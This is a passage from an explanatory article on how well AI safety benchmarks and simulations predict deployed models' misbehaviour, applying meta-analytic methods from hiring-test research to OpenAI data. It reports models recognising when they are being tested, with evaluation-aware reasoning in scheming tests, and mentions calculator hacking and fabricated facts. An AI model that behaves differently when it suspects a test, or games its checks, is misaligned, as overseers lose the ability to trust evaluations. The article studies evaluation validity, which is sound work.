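After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes, both of which had favoured the simulation. One had made the benchmark's estimates worse than they should have been. The other was a copying error that put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 268.

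| Forecasts | p-value against no change | p-value against the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 6 March | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| 20 April | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| After corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The p-values come from a sign-flip test. If two forecasts were equally good, the difference between them in any category would be as likely to favour one as the other. Nine categories allow 512 combinations of signs, and 24 of those (4.7%, just under the usual 5% limit) gave the simulation an average advantage at least as large as the real one. Williams and colleagues nevertheless say the result shouldn't count as confirmatory, because they changed the inputs after seeing the outcomes. The counts of correct directions, such as 16 of 27, weren't among the registered tests either, and two of the three releases they cover were analysed only in retrospect.

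Revising the simulation improved its forecasts substantially. OpenAI had published an early version in the GPT-5.4 card, comparing simulated GPT-5.4 replies with figures for GPT-5.2. These forecasts predicted the direction of change correctly in only four of the nine benchmark categories, compared with seven for both the revised simulation and the benchmark. OpenAI described the early estimates as a pilot, useful mainly for spotting large deteriorations. It expected the real rates to be lower because the estimates did not account for its other safeguards. The rates that Williams and colleagues later measured were higher than the estimates in 10 of 11 categories, although changes in how OpenAI took the measurements may partly explain this.

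The third hypothesis did better, as an automated search of GPT-5.4's conversations found no new kind of misalignment. The same kind of search would have found calculator hacking in a simulation of GPT-5.1 before that model's release. Challenging Prompts could not have found it because the benchmark covers only disallowed content. The conclusion about GPT-5.4 assumes that the search never misses a behaviour that occurs ten or more times in the sample, and calculator hacking is the only example that supports this assumption.

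Later releases have added little evidence so far. According to the GPT-5.6 card, OpenAI had changed the simulation so much by July 2026 that it couldn't fairly check its forecasts for GPT-5.5. It did replay GPT-5.5's own conversations with GPT-5.5, and found a median error of 1.2-fold for disallowed content and 1.5-fold for other misbehaviour. This tests how realistic the simulation is, but not how well it predicts a new model's behaviour.

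### A public test made of ordinary conversations

Outside researchers can't replay ChatGPT's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each wrote a new final reply to 100,000 of these conversations. Because the prompts are fixed, the repeat also tests whether a benchmark predicts better when its prompts are ordinary instead of difficult.

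Estimates from WildChat were less accurate than those from recent private data, with an average error of 2.4-fold rather than 1.75-fold. But they identified the better of two models 63.9% of the time, significantly more often than chance. If scores and rates followed a bell curve, that would correspond to a correlation of about 0.4.

*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the comparison to 19 categories and five models, adding GPT-5 and the older o3. Across all models and categories, the correlation between the WildChat and production rates was 0.65, and 95% of the predictions were within about 11-fold of the actual rate. The paper also ranked the models within each category, so that knowing which misbehaviours are common would not improve the score. The average rank correlation was 0.57. This is the most favourable result from these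 datasets for the idea that a fixed public test can predict how models differ in real use.

Other benchmarks may do less well. All five models come from one company, and five is very few for a ranking. The same grader scored both the test replies and the real ones, so a bias against one model's style would lower that model's scores on both and raise the correlation. WildChat also predicted poorly where its conversations differ most from current use. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. In the six categories most closely tied to agents and tools, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories.

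An outsider would usually also lack access to the models' private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misalignment from 3.6-fold to 4.0-fold, and detection of concealed uncertainty worsened the most.

Sheahan and Carroll then gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic tool that tests models in invented high-stakes scenarios, and the two methods ranked them almost identically (rank correlation 0.97). This is surprising, given how often safety benchmarks disagree in the study by Desai and colleagues. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both methods may mostly reflect common failures, such as invented facts or poorly judged refusals, rather than the rare and dangerous behaviour that Petri is meant to find. They had no production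 data for the other companies' models, so the correlation only measures agreement between two tests.

### Whether models recognise the test

A benchmark could also fail to predict real behaviour because models detect that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from real use or from an evaluation. In every group of traditional tests, it classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts as evaluations, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones. The tests often contained obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

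A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted while working, so Williams and colleagues searched the reasoning that GPT-5.2 had written during the tasks. In tests designed to detect scheming or cheating, the reasoning included a statement that the model was probably in an alignment test in 1.2% to 26.8% of cases, depending on the group of tests. In real conversations, the figure was 0.018%.

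These results are a serious concern for tests of deception, but they don't explain the poor record of Challenging Prompts, which wasn't among the tests examined. Its prompts come from real conversations, so models may find them harder to recognise as tests. Its poor record seems more likely to come from the deliberate choice of difficult cases.

Simulations may also become easier for models to detect, especially in tasks that use software tools, because a second model has to invent some of the tools' results. Williams and colleagues tested this with about 120,000 of OpenAI's internal coding tasks. A judge shown a real and a simulated transcript mistook the simulated one for the real one 11.6% of the time. When the tool simulator also had the original transcript, a copy of the code, past tool results and read-only network access, this rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

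The match was less close with a newer model. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar simulation with 54,218 coding tasks, in which the judge chose the simulated transcript 42.6% of the time. Astra's reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 9.6% of the tasks, compared with 2.8% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.76% in the original traffic. Several models produced that traffic, so some of the gap may come from differences between models rather than flaws in the simulation. For that reason, OpenAI considers the judge's choices more informative.

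### From graded replies to harm

The grader judges whether a reply breaks a rule, not whether it causes harm. A grade can't show whether the user was a criminal or a novelist, or whether anybody acted on the answer. Some of the flagged replies don't break a rule either. GPT-5.5 at first scored poorly for hate on Challenging Prompts, with a failure rate of 13.2%. OpenAI investigated and found that the score came from requests to translate hateful text, which its policies allow. The grader for fabricated facts, the most common misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's traffic, is also known to raise false alarms.

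The production rate also counts every flagged reply equally, so rates of 110 per 100,000 for disallowed sexual content and 4.6 per 100,000 for extremism don't show which did more damage. OpenAI doesn't expect the simulation to measure anything that happens in fewer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, so the rarest dangers are missing.

The rate of flagged replies in production could still rank models correctly by harm if a flagged reply were about equally likely to lead to harm whichever model wrote it. This may not be true across model generations. A more capable model probably gives criminals more useful help, so a newer model could cause more harm even if a smaller share of its replies is flagged.

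Incident counts measure harm more directly, but none of the studies discussed so far relates safety benchmark scores to incident counts across models. Extending the OpenAI data to incident counts would be difficult because all four models came into use within about seven months and many incident reports don't include the model version.

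## Validity generalization: separating real differences from sampling error

The OpenAI data amount to several small studies of one benchmark. Each category of disallowed content has a benchmark failure rate and a production rate for the same four models, so each category has its own correlation. Those correlations run from −0.71 to 0.92, which suggests that the benchmark predicts some kinds of misbehaviour well and others in the wrong direction. Psychologists who studied hiring tests saw similar scatter for decades and mostly treated it as real differences. They changed their minds because of validity generalization, a form of meta-analysis that estimates how much the results would have differed if the true correlation had been the same everywhere.

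### Fifty years of conflicting results

From about 1925 into the 1970s, psychologists kept finding that hiring tests that seemed to work in one company seemed useless in another, even when the job was the same. Edwin Ghiselli, who reviewed many of these studies in the 1960s, concluded that validity varied considerably from place to place. The accepted explanation, called situational specificity, was that apparently identical jobs differed in subtle ways that no job analysis could detect. According to *The impact of research synthesis methods on industrial–organizational psychology* (DeGeest and Schmidt, 2011), employers therefore had to pay for a new validation study in every setting, and some researchers gave up hope of building general knowledge.

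In 1977, Frank Schmidt and John Hunter proposed a simpler explanation. Most of the studies were small, so their correlations would have varied widely even if the test worked equally well everywhere. Other artifacts, such as unreliable performance ratings and calculation errors, added to the spread. Schmidt and Hunter suggested that without any of these artifacts, the variation might disappear.

DeGeest and Schmidt give an example with 16 studies of one clerical test, each from a different organisation. The correlations ranged from 0.02 to 0.39, and only half were statistically significant. But the studies had as few as 30 people, and sampling error accounted for 98% of the variance in the correlations, so the test probably worked about equally well in all 16 organisations.

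Researchers can also test situational specificity more directly. If differences between workplaces cause the variation, repeated studies in a single workplace should agree. *Refinements in Validity Generalization Methods* (Schmidt, Law and colleagues, 1993) cites two investigations in which correlations from the same setting varied about as much as correlations from different settings usually do, and sampling error explained all of the variation. Similarly, when Wang and colleagues randomly drew sets of seven AI models from a panel of 18, the correlations varied widely even though the tests stayed the same.

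Schmidt helped invent the method and is an author of both accounts, so they are not neutral histories. Still, the main conclusion about hiring tests became widely accepted. *Impact of Assessments of Validity Generalization and Situational Specificity* describes standardised tests as more valid and more consistent across jobs than psychologists had believed. The stronger claim, that workplaces make no real difference, has never been as widely accepted.

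### The basic procedure

Suppose there are k studies, and study i has nᵢ cases and a correlation of rᵢ. In hiring research the cases are workers, and here they are AI models. The analysis starts with the average correlation, giving larger studies more weight:

r̄ = Σ nᵢrᵢ / Σ nᵢ.

The observed variance measures how far the studies' results are from that average, with the same weights:

observed variance = Σ nᵢ(rᵢ − r̄)² / Σ nᵢ.

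The next step is to calculate how much variance sampling error alone would produce if every study had the same true correlation:

expected sampling variance = (1 − r̄²)² / (n − 1),

where n is the number of cases in each study, or the average number if the studies differ in size. Subtracting this from the observed variance gives the remainder. The square root of the remainder estimates the heterogeneity, tau, which is the standard deviation of the true correlations. If the remainder is negative, the estimate of tau is zero.

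In the clerical example, r̄ is 0.20 and the correlations have a standard deviation of 0.08, so the observed variance is 0.0064. Studies of 150 people each would have an expected sampling variance of (1 − 0.04)²/149, or 0.0062, which leaves only about 0.0002 of the variance unexplained by sampling error.

metafor's *Hunter and Schmidt Method*, a guide to running this analysis in a statistical software package, calls it the "bare-bones" version because it corrects for sampling error and nothing else. Fuller versions also correct for unreliable measurements and for samples that vary too little.

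The expected sampling variance depends on the true correlation, which nobody knows. The average correlation across studies is a better estimate of it than each study's own r, which Schmidt and Hunter originally used, because the average contains much less error. The errors from using individual correlations also don't cancel. Schmidt and colleagues give an example where the true correlation is 0.20. If a study finds a correlation of 0.40, its sampling variance will be underestimated by 23%, but if it finds zero, the variance will be overestimated by only 9%. On balance, the analyst attributes too little of the spread to chance and too much to real differences.

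Weighting by sample size also avoids a bias that can arise when studies are weighted by their estimated precision, as in many meta-analyses. For correlations, the usual precision formula depends on r itself, so a study that overestimates the strength of a correlation looks more precise and gets extra weight. In simulations designed to resemble psychological research, Stanley, Doucouliagos and Havranek (2025), in *Reducing the biases of the conventional meta-analysis of correlations*, found that Hunter and Schmidt's sample-size weights were less biased than conventional random-effects methods.

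### The 75% rule

Some artifacts can't be corrected because nobody knows where they are. Researchers mistype figures, misplace decimal points and miscalculate. Williams and colleagues caught the copying error in their own registered figures, but a meta-analyst working from published papers often couldn't catch such an error.

Hunter and Schmidt therefore proposed a rule of thumb. If the artifacts an analyst can correct for explain at least 75% of the observed variance, the analyst should assume that uncorrected artifacts explain the rest and treat the true correlation as the same in every study. If the correctable artifacts explain less than 75%, the analyst should look for moderators, which are features of the studies that change the size of the correlation.

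James, Demaree and Mulaik criticized the rule in 1986, along with the other methods and conclusions of validity generalization. Schmidt, Hunter and colleagues (1988) replied in *Validity Generalization and Situational Specificity* that the critique was flawed, ignored most of the published evidence, and had no bearing on how employers should use the findings.

The threshold is a convention, not a significance test, and the percentage it relies on is an estimate. In 1993, Schmidt and colleagues analysed 32 sets of correlations for clerical jobs, each covering one type of test and one group of occupations. With the original method, artifacts explained 23% of the variance in one set and 377% in another, which had only seven correlations. A figure above 100% means that the results were more alike than chance would normally make them.

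### Confidence and credibility intervals

A meta-analysis can report two kinds of interval around the same average correlation. The confidence interval for the average narrows as studies accumulate. A credibility interval shows how much the true correlation varies across settings. For instance, an 80% credibility interval is meant to contain the true correlations of 80% of settings. More studies make its endpoints more accurate, but it never shrinks to a point if the settings really differ.

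The metafor guide analyses 160 correlations between job interviews and job performance. The average is 0.20, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.26. Sampling error explains only about a quarter of the variance, and tau is 0.134. The 80% credibility interval is 0.20 ± 1.28 × 0.134, or 0.03 to 0.37. So interviews clearly predict performance on average, but the correlation is close to zero in some settings and almost twice the average in others. According to DeGeest and Schmidt, unexplained variation of this kind led researchers to examine how interviews were conducted, especially whether interviewers asked every applicant the same questions.

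A regulator considering one benchmark for one kind of harm needs the credibility interval, because the confidence interval could exclude zero by a wide margin even if that benchmark predicted nothing.

The two intervals also correspond to a weaker and a stronger claim that validity generalizes. The weaker claim is that nearly all settings have a true correlation above zero. Researchers often check this with the 90% credibility value, which 90% of true correlations should exceed and which is also the lower end of the 80% interval. For interviews this value is 0.03, so the weaker claim just holds. The stronger claim is that tau is zero, but for interviews it is well above zero.

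### The eight correlations in the OpenAI data

Williams and colleagues don't report correlations between benchmark scores and production rates within each category, so the figures here are a new calculation from the raw percentages and rates in their published table. The calculation omits extremism because every model scored zero on those prompts, and a correlation needs scores that vary. That leaves eight categories with four models each.

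| Category | Correlation across four models | Average of the other seven |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.92 | 0.24 |
| Graphic violence | 0.76 | 0.26 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.51 | 0.30 |
| Harassment | 0.23 | 0.34 |
| Hate | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Sexual content | −0.07 | 0.38 |
| Violent wrongdoing | −0.71 | 0.47 |

A correlation from four models is extremely unstable. If the true correlation were zero and both measures followed a bell curve, the result would be equally likely to fall anywhere between −1 and 1, and three studies in ten would find a correlation above 0.7 or below −0.7. The differences in this list may therefore be sampling error, even though it would be easy to invent explanations for them. For example, requests about self-harm might be much the same in a test and in real use, while people planning violence disguise what they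 want.

The self-harm correlation depends heavily on GPT-5.4, which had both the lowest benchmark failure rate and the lowest production rate in that category. The correlation is 0.92 across all four models but 0.49 without GPT-5.4. Fisher's formula gives a 95% interval of −0.36 to 0.998 for the four-model result and −0.99 to 0.79 for violent wrongdoing. The two most different results in the table are therefore both compatible with any true correlation from −0.36 to 0.79.

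All eight correlations come from four models, so they have equal weight:

- The average correlation is 0.32.
- The observed variance is 0.248, which is a standard deviation of about 0.50.
- The expected sampling variance is (1 − 0.32²)²/3, or 0.267 before rounding the average.
- The remainder is 0.248 − 0.267, or −0.019, so the estimate of tau is zero.

Sampling error explains 108% of the observed variance, which passes the 75% rule. A benchmark with the same moderate validity in every category could have produced all of this variation, including the −0.71.

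The standard error of the average is √(0.267/8), or 0.183, which gives a rough 95% confidence interval of −0.03 to 0.68. The benchmark would be useless if the true value were at the bottom of this range, and a better predictor than most hiring tests if it were at the top. The average suggests some predictive validity but doesn't establish it.

### How crude the formulas are with four models

The formula for sampling variance is an approximation for large samples, but these samples have only four cases each. With so few cases, r also tends to be too close to zero. If the data are normally distributed, a true correlation of about 0.38 would give an average r of 0.32 and an exact sampling variance of 0.287. The observed variance is also slightly biased, and dividing by seven instead of eight corrects this, raising it to 0.283. The sampling and observed variances are still nearly equal, so the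 main result is not an artifact of the approximation.

The choice of which r to put in the formula matters far more here than in hiring research. Using each category's own correlation would give an average sampling variance of only 0.167. Sampling error would then explain 67% of the spread, which is below the 75% rule's threshold, and an analyst would start looking for reasons why the benchmark predicts self-harm and not violent wrongdoing. This calculation is clearly wrong because it gives the self-harm correlation of 0.92 a standard error of just 0.09, even though that correlation comes from only four models. A reader who saw only the percentage would have no way to notice the mistake.

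Different ways of calculating the interval also disagree.

| Method | Pooled correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Expected sampling variance | 0.32 | −0.03 to 0.68 |
| Observed spread, the usual Hunter–Schmidt standard error | 0.32 | −0.02 to 0.67 |
| Observed spread, allowing for having only eight results | 0.32 | −0.12 to 0.77 |
| Averaging on Fisher's z scale | 0.42 | −0.24 to 0.82 |

Fisher's scale stretches correlations near 1, so the self-harm result pulls the average up. The standard error on this scale is also slightly too large with four models. Every method's interval includes zero, and all the intervals are probably too narrow, because the eight correlations come from the same four models and so are not independent.

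Revised benchmark scores change the results less than the choice of method does. Using OpenAI's later figures for GPT-5.2 lowers the correlation for hate from 0.22 to 0.06 and hardly changes the one for sexual content involving minors. The average correlation falls from 0.32 to 0.30.

### Can a few studies show that validity generalizes?

When tau is estimated at zero, the credibility interval shrinks to a single point, 0.32, as if the benchmark's validity were known to be identical in every category. But the average itself is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from about zero to 0.7.

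Tett, Hundley and Christiansen (2017), in *Meta-Analysis and the Myth of Generalizability*, object to such conclusions. Researchers can usually make the unexplained variance small by dividing studies into narrower groups, such as one type of test for one type of job. But each group then has fewer studies, and estimates of the average correlation and the spread around it are unreliable when they come from a small number of studies. An analysis can therefore appear to show that validity generalizes when it has too little data to support that claim, and the claim covers only a narrow set of circumstances.

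The OpenAI example fits this description closely. Suppose the true correlations had a standard deviation of 0.3, so that they mostly lay between about −0.3 and 0.9. That would be a large practical difference between categories, but it would raise the expected variance of the eight results by less than 0.1, and chance alone typically moves that variance by about 0.13. The calculation would therefore often give the same result whether the true correlations were identical or very different. The data also come from only one company, one benchmark and one grader, so even a true tau of zero would apply only to categories of Challenging Prompts used on OpenAI's models.

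Schmidt and colleagues addressed the problem of having few studies in 1993, calling it second-order sampling error. The formula predicts how much variance chance will produce on average, but any particular set of studies may have more or less. They acknowledged that this deviation can be large in percentage terms when there are few studies, and that it affects the estimated spread more than the estimated average. They proposed combining several meta-analyses of the same question, so that those with more chance variance than predicted offset those with less.

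When results happen to be very similar, the percentage of variance that artifacts explain can be enormous and distort an ordinary average. Schmidt and colleagues therefore average the reciprocals and then convert back. If artifacts explain 50% of the variance in one analysis and 200% in another, the ordinary average is 125%. The reciprocals are 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25 and convert back to a better estimate of 80%. They also warn against rounding figures above 100% down to 100%, because figures that are too low by chance aren't rounded up.

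By this method, artifacts explained an average of 70% of the variance across the 32 clerical sets with the original procedure. The figure rose to 74% when Schmidt and colleagues used the average correlation in the sampling formula, and to 82% when they also removed certain types of correlation that have larger sampling errors. For five standard mental abilities, such as verbal ability and reasoning, the final figure was 87%. The estimated standard deviation of the true correlations fell from 0.150 to 0.106 over all 32 sets. Schmidt and colleagues think that uncorrected artifacts could explain the remaining variance. They point to three projects in which one research team ran carefully controlled studies in many organisations, and artifacts explained all of the variance on average.

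This is a good answer for hiring tests, mainly because there was so much data. Several of the clerical sets had more than a hundred correlations each, and the largest covered over 20,000 people. The remaining 13% to 18% of the variance could still reflect real differences between workplaces, but a shortage of studies can't explain the whole pattern.

In the OpenAI example, Schmidt's argument gives a strong reason not to trust the individual correlations, but no reason to believe that the benchmark is equally valid in every category. A developer who dropped the violent wrongdoing prompts because their correlation was −0.71, or relied on the self-harm prompts because theirs was 0.92, would repeat the mistake that employers made with small local studies. The pooled correlation of 0.32 is a better guess for either category than the category's own correlation.

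The two sides disagree about what to assume when data are scarce. Schmidt and Hunter assume by default that differences between studies are artifacts, and they had hundreds of hiring studies to support this. AI safety has no comparable body of studies, and some evidence points the other way. Desai and colleagues found that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models differently, so they are unlikely to all predict harm equally well. Until there are more data, it is safer to assume that validity varies between benchmarks by an unknown amount than to take the estimate of zero variation literally.

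Larger studies would separate real differences from sampling error faster than more categories would. With an average correlation of 0.32, sampling error has a standard deviation of about 0.52 in a four-model study and 0.21 in a 20-model study. A real standard deviation of 0.3 would therefore be fairly easy to detect with a handful of 20-model studies. A real standard deviation of 0.1, like the one that remained in the clerical data, would equal the sampling error only in studies of about 81 models, so detecting it with fewer models would take a large number of studies.

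## Correcting for noisy measures and for a narrow range of models

The pooled correlation of 0.32 is between imperfect benchmark scores and imperfect measures of misbehaviour, and it covers only models that OpenAI chose to release. Both limitations could make it lower than the correlation a forecaster cares about. Psychologists have formulas to correct for both, and they nearly doubled the reported validity of some hiring tests by using them, but they now disagree about whether those corrections were too large.

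### How noise weakens a correlation

A correlation is the covariance of two variables (how much they rise and fall together) divided by the product of their standard deviations. Random errors in a benchmark score are unrelated to how much harm a model causes, so on average they don't change the covariance. But they increase the standard deviation of the scores, which brings the correlation closer to zero. Random errors in the outcome have the same effect.

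If a score has a reliability of 0.8, true differences account for 80% of its variance, and noise multiplies the correlation by √0.8. The attenuation formula reverses this for both variables:

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability of score × reliability of outcome).

Suppose the observed correlation is 0.3, and the reliability is 0.8 for the score and 0.4 for the outcome. The square root of 0.8 × 0.4 is 0.57, so the corrected correlation is 0.3 / 0.57, or 0.53.

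The correction adds no information about the models. It divides the standard error by the same 0.57, which raises it from about 0.30 to 0.54 with ten models. The 95% interval of −0.41 to 0.78 widens to −0.72 to 1.38, which still includes zero and now also includes impossible values above 1. The result also depends on accurate reliabilities. The corrected correlation would be 0.43 if the outcome's reliability were 0.6, and 0.75 if it were 0.2.

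The formula assumes that errors in the score and the outcome are independent. They may not be if one grader judges both, as in the WildChat comparison. Correcting for noise could then further inflate a figure that the grader's bias had already made too high.

### Whether to correct the score as well

In *Implications of Direct and Indirect Range Restriction for Meta-Analysis Methods and Findings*, Hunter, Schmidt and Le distinguish the correlation between error-free measures from operational validity, which describes how well a test works in practice. Operational validity corrects for errors in the measure of job performance but not for errors in the test, because employers care about actual performance but have to choose applicants using the test scores they have.

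Someone using a safety benchmark is in the same position. In the example, correcting only for noise in the outcome gives 0.3/√0.4, or 0.47. The figure of 0.53 applies to a benchmark with no random error, which nobody has, but people who build benchmarks can use it to see how much they could gain by reducing the noise. Doubling the number of independent prompts would halve the error variance and raise the score's reliability from 0.8 to 0.89, but operational validity would rise only from 0.47 to 0.50.

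### Noise in OpenAI's production rates

Part of the outcome's reliability can be estimated for the four OpenAI models. The sample has about 200,000 conversations for each of three models and 700,000 for GPT-5.4, so each production rate comes from a count whose Poisson noise is known. A rough reliability for each category is the variance of the four rates minus their average noise variance, all divided by the variance of the rates.

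| Category | Correlation with benchmark | Estimated reliability of production rates |
|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.92 | 0 |
| Graphic violence | 0.76 | 0.30 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.51 | 0.84 |
| Harassment | 0.23 | 0.92 |
| Hate | 0.22 | 0.95 |
| Sexual content | −0.07 | 0.95 |
| Violent wrongdoing | −0.71 | 0.85 |

The two highest correlations are in the categories with the least reliable outcomes. The self-harm rates correspond to about 11, 11, 10 and 26 flagged replies, counts that four models with identical true rates could easily have produced. The benchmark's best result may therefore be a correlation with noise.

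Correcting each category separately would give absurd results. The correlation for graphic violence would become 0.76/√0.30, or about 1.4, which is above the maximum of 1, and correcting the one for self-harm would require dividing by zero. Meta-analysts can instead divide the average correlation by the average factor by which noise shrinks correlations. That factor is about 0.78 for these outcomes, so the correction would raise the pooled correlation from 0.32 to 0.41.

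However, that calculation assumes that reliability is unrelated to the strength of the correlation. Leaving out the two noisiest categories lowers the average to 0.15 instead, and four models are too few to tell which figure is closer to the truth. The reliabilities are also rough, and they account only for counting noise, not for grading errors or changes in each model's rate over time. In a typical category, those changes were larger than the differences between models.

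### Direct and indirect range restriction

Range restriction distorts a correlation when the cases observed vary less than the population of interest. Hunter and colleagues give the example of a university that wants to know how well a graduate entrance exam predicts performance among all applicants, but can see only how well its admitted students do. If it admitted only people with high scores, their scores differ little compared with everything else that affects performance, so the correlation is lower among them than it would be among all applicants.

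If the university chose students by their exam scores alone, the restriction is direct. The correction is

corrected r = U × r / √(1 + (U² − 1) × r²),

where U is the standard deviation of scores in the full population divided by the standard deviation among the cases observed. If the observed spread is half the full spread, U is 2, and a correlation of 0.3 becomes 0.6/√1.27, or 0.53. This matches the result of the earlier noise correction only by coincidence. Correcting for noise in the outcome first and then for range would turn 0.3 into 0.47 and then 0.73.

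The formula assumes that the relationship is a straight line, with the same scatter around it, over the whole range. Nobody can check this for the missing cases.

If the university admitted students on something else correlated with exam scores, such as grades and letters of recommendation, the restriction is indirect. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2021) calculated how much each kind of selection narrows the scores on a perfectly reliable test in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*. The figures below are the standard deviation of scores among those hired, where the standard deviation among all applicants is 1.

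| Basis for hiring | Top half hired | Top 10% hired |
|---|---|---|
| The test itself | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Something that correlates 0.9 with the test | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| Something that correlates 0.7 | 0.83 | 0.76 |
| Something that correlates 0.5 | 0.92 | 0.89 |

Indirect selection therefore narrows the scores much less than direct selection does, unless the two measures are nearly the same. But when it does narrow them, the direct formula corrects too little. Selecting people on another measure narrows the range of their true abilities but leaves the random error in their test scores unchanged, so the scores narrow less than the abilities do. Hunter and colleagues estimated that meta-analyses using the direct formula had understated the validity of general mental ability tests by about 25%.

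### Which models a correction would describe

Developers may fix or withhold a model that fails its safety tests, so the models in public use could have a much narrower range of scores than all the models developers have trained. If a developer released all the models that passed one benchmark, and only those models, the range restriction would be direct. Release decisions usually depend on several tests as well as cost and performance, which makes the restriction indirect and probably weaker. Sackett, Berry and colleagues give figures for the same problem in hiring in *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*. If an employer averages four tests that correlate 0.25 with one another, each test correlates only 0.66 with the average.

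A correction for range restriction estimates what the correlation would be if developers had released all of their candidate models unchanged. A developer deciding whether to release an unfixed model might want this estimate. A customer choosing between two models on the market doesn't need it, because the uncorrected correlation already applies to the range of models available. A regulator's needs fall between the two, since the models it reviews have usually passed the developer's own checks.

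Psychologists have argued about the same issue. Schoen (2023), in *Hocus-pocus and hydraulics functions*, calls using corrected validities to select people "a dubious practice". According to Sackett and colleagues' summary, Schoen argues that range restriction exists in the real world, so correcting for it describes a world that doesn't exist. They answer that an employer has to choose from the whole applicant pool, so the correlation in that pool is the relevant one. This is a good answer for employers because they could have hired the applicants they rejected. It applies less clearly to AI, where a developer may retrain a failed model and release it later with a different score and different behaviour.

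A study's range of models can also be too wide. If it includes small, old or deliberately modified models, its scores may vary more than those of the models a regulator has to compare. U is then below 1, and the formula lowers the correlation. A correlation of 0.53 in a research panel would fall to 0.30 among leading models whose scores varied half as much.

### The dispute over hiring tests

Few hiring studies report all the values these formulas need, so meta-analysts usually collect the reliabilities and restriction ratios from the studies that do report them. This set of values is called an artifact distribution. Meta-analysts use its average to correct the average correlation from all the studies, and its variance to estimate how much of the spread in results comes from differences in artifacts. This works if the studies that report the values are effectively a random sample of all the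 studies.

Sackett and colleagues argued in 2021 that this is usually false for range restriction. Calculating U requires applicants' scores, which usually only predictive studies have, because they test people before hiring. But in many of these meta-analyses, about 80% of the studies are concurrent, meaning researchers tested current employees whom the company had hired in some other way. Range restriction in those studies is indirect and usually small. For example, one European meta-analysis of cognitive ability tests had 120 studies but restriction estimates for only 20. Applying the average U from those 20 studies, 1.61, to every study raised the average validity from 0.40 to 0.62, even though 78% of the studies had tested current employees.

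Some analysts had estimated U from the share of applicants a company hired, which assumes that the company chose people by test score alone. Sackett and colleagues checked this method with data from 174 colleges on the SAT, an American college entrance exam. The colleges made offers to 62% of applicants on average, which would imply a U of 1.54, but the actual average was 1.2. Another meta-analysis had no data on how employers had originally hired the people in its concurrent studies, so it used an assumed hiring rate of 5%. That assumption helped raise the estimated validity of structured interviews, in which every applicant gets the same questions, to 0.70.

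The standard reference on hiring methods was a 1998 summary by Schmidt and Hunter, which reported the same validity for cognitive ability tests and structured interviews.

| | Observed correlation | Corrected for noise in performance ratings | Also corrected for range (1998 estimate) | Revised estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability tests | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Structured interviews | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.42 |

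The first three columns use the data behind the 1998 summary, while the revised estimates include other datasets. Removing the range correction accounts for 0.15 of the 0.20 drop in the estimate for cognitive ability. The rest comes mainly from including more types of jobs and newer studies. Structured interviews became the best single predictor on average, but their validity varies widely: Sackett, Zhang and colleagues later gave an 80% credibility interval of 0.18 to 0.66.

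Much of the argument about cognitive ability concerns how much less employees' test scores varied than applicants' scores. The 1998 estimate came from studies of the General Aptitude Test Battery, a test that US employment offices used. Hunter had no scores from applicants, so he combined employees from many jobs and used their spread in place of the applicants'. This suggested that scores within a typical job varied only 0.67 times as much as applicants' scores. But employers hadn't used the test to hire these employees. Indirect selection could have narrowed the scores that much only if employers had used something almost identical to the test and rejected most applicants. Sackett and colleagues found it implausible that most employers had done so.

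Oh, Le, and Roth (2023) disagree in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale*. They argue that a correlation of 0.9 between the test and the real basis for hiring is not implausible, and that hiring 30% of applicants or fewer is not extreme. They also argue that the revised analysis used a correction method that understates the restriction.

Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, point out that one large analysis found similar correlations in predictive studies (0.23) and concurrent ones (0.21), which suggests similar range restriction in both. They also defend Hunter's choice of population because employment offices used the test to advise unemployed people about careers, so the relevant applicant pool may have been the whole workforce. Validity also varied with the measure of performance. In a set of older studies, cognitive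 ability had a validity of 0.27 for supervisors' ratings and 0.49 for hands-on tests of job performance, both corrected for noise in the outcome but not for range.

In *A reply to commentaries*, Sackett and colleagues say that comparisons of predictive and concurrent studies often mix predictive studies in which employers used the test scores to hire people with those in which they didn't. A 1984 meta-analysis that separated them found average correlations of 0.26 when employers had used the scores, 0.30 when they hadn't, and 0.34 in concurrent studies. One would expect this pattern if using a test for hiring restricts the range of its scores most.

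They also report that two other researchers went back to the original technical reports and calculated Hunter's ratio as 0.77 instead of 0.67. Sackett and colleagues adjusted this to 0.86, because applicants for a particular job vary about 10% less than the whole workforce. In a newer set of studies covering about 38,000 people, the estimated spread among applicants was only 6% larger than among employees.

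Applied to the 0.36 in the table, the direct formula gives a validity of 0.50 with Hunter's ratio, 0.45 with a ratio of 0.77, and 0.41 with 0.86. There is fairly strong evidence that range restriction was milder than Hunter assumed. *A Longitudinal Meta-Analysis of Range Restriction Estimates and General Mental Ability Validity* (Steel and Fariborzi, 2024) also identifies the use of national norms instead of recent local applicant data as a source of overcorrection. But Sackett and colleagues made no range correction to these studies, so their estimate could be somewhat low.

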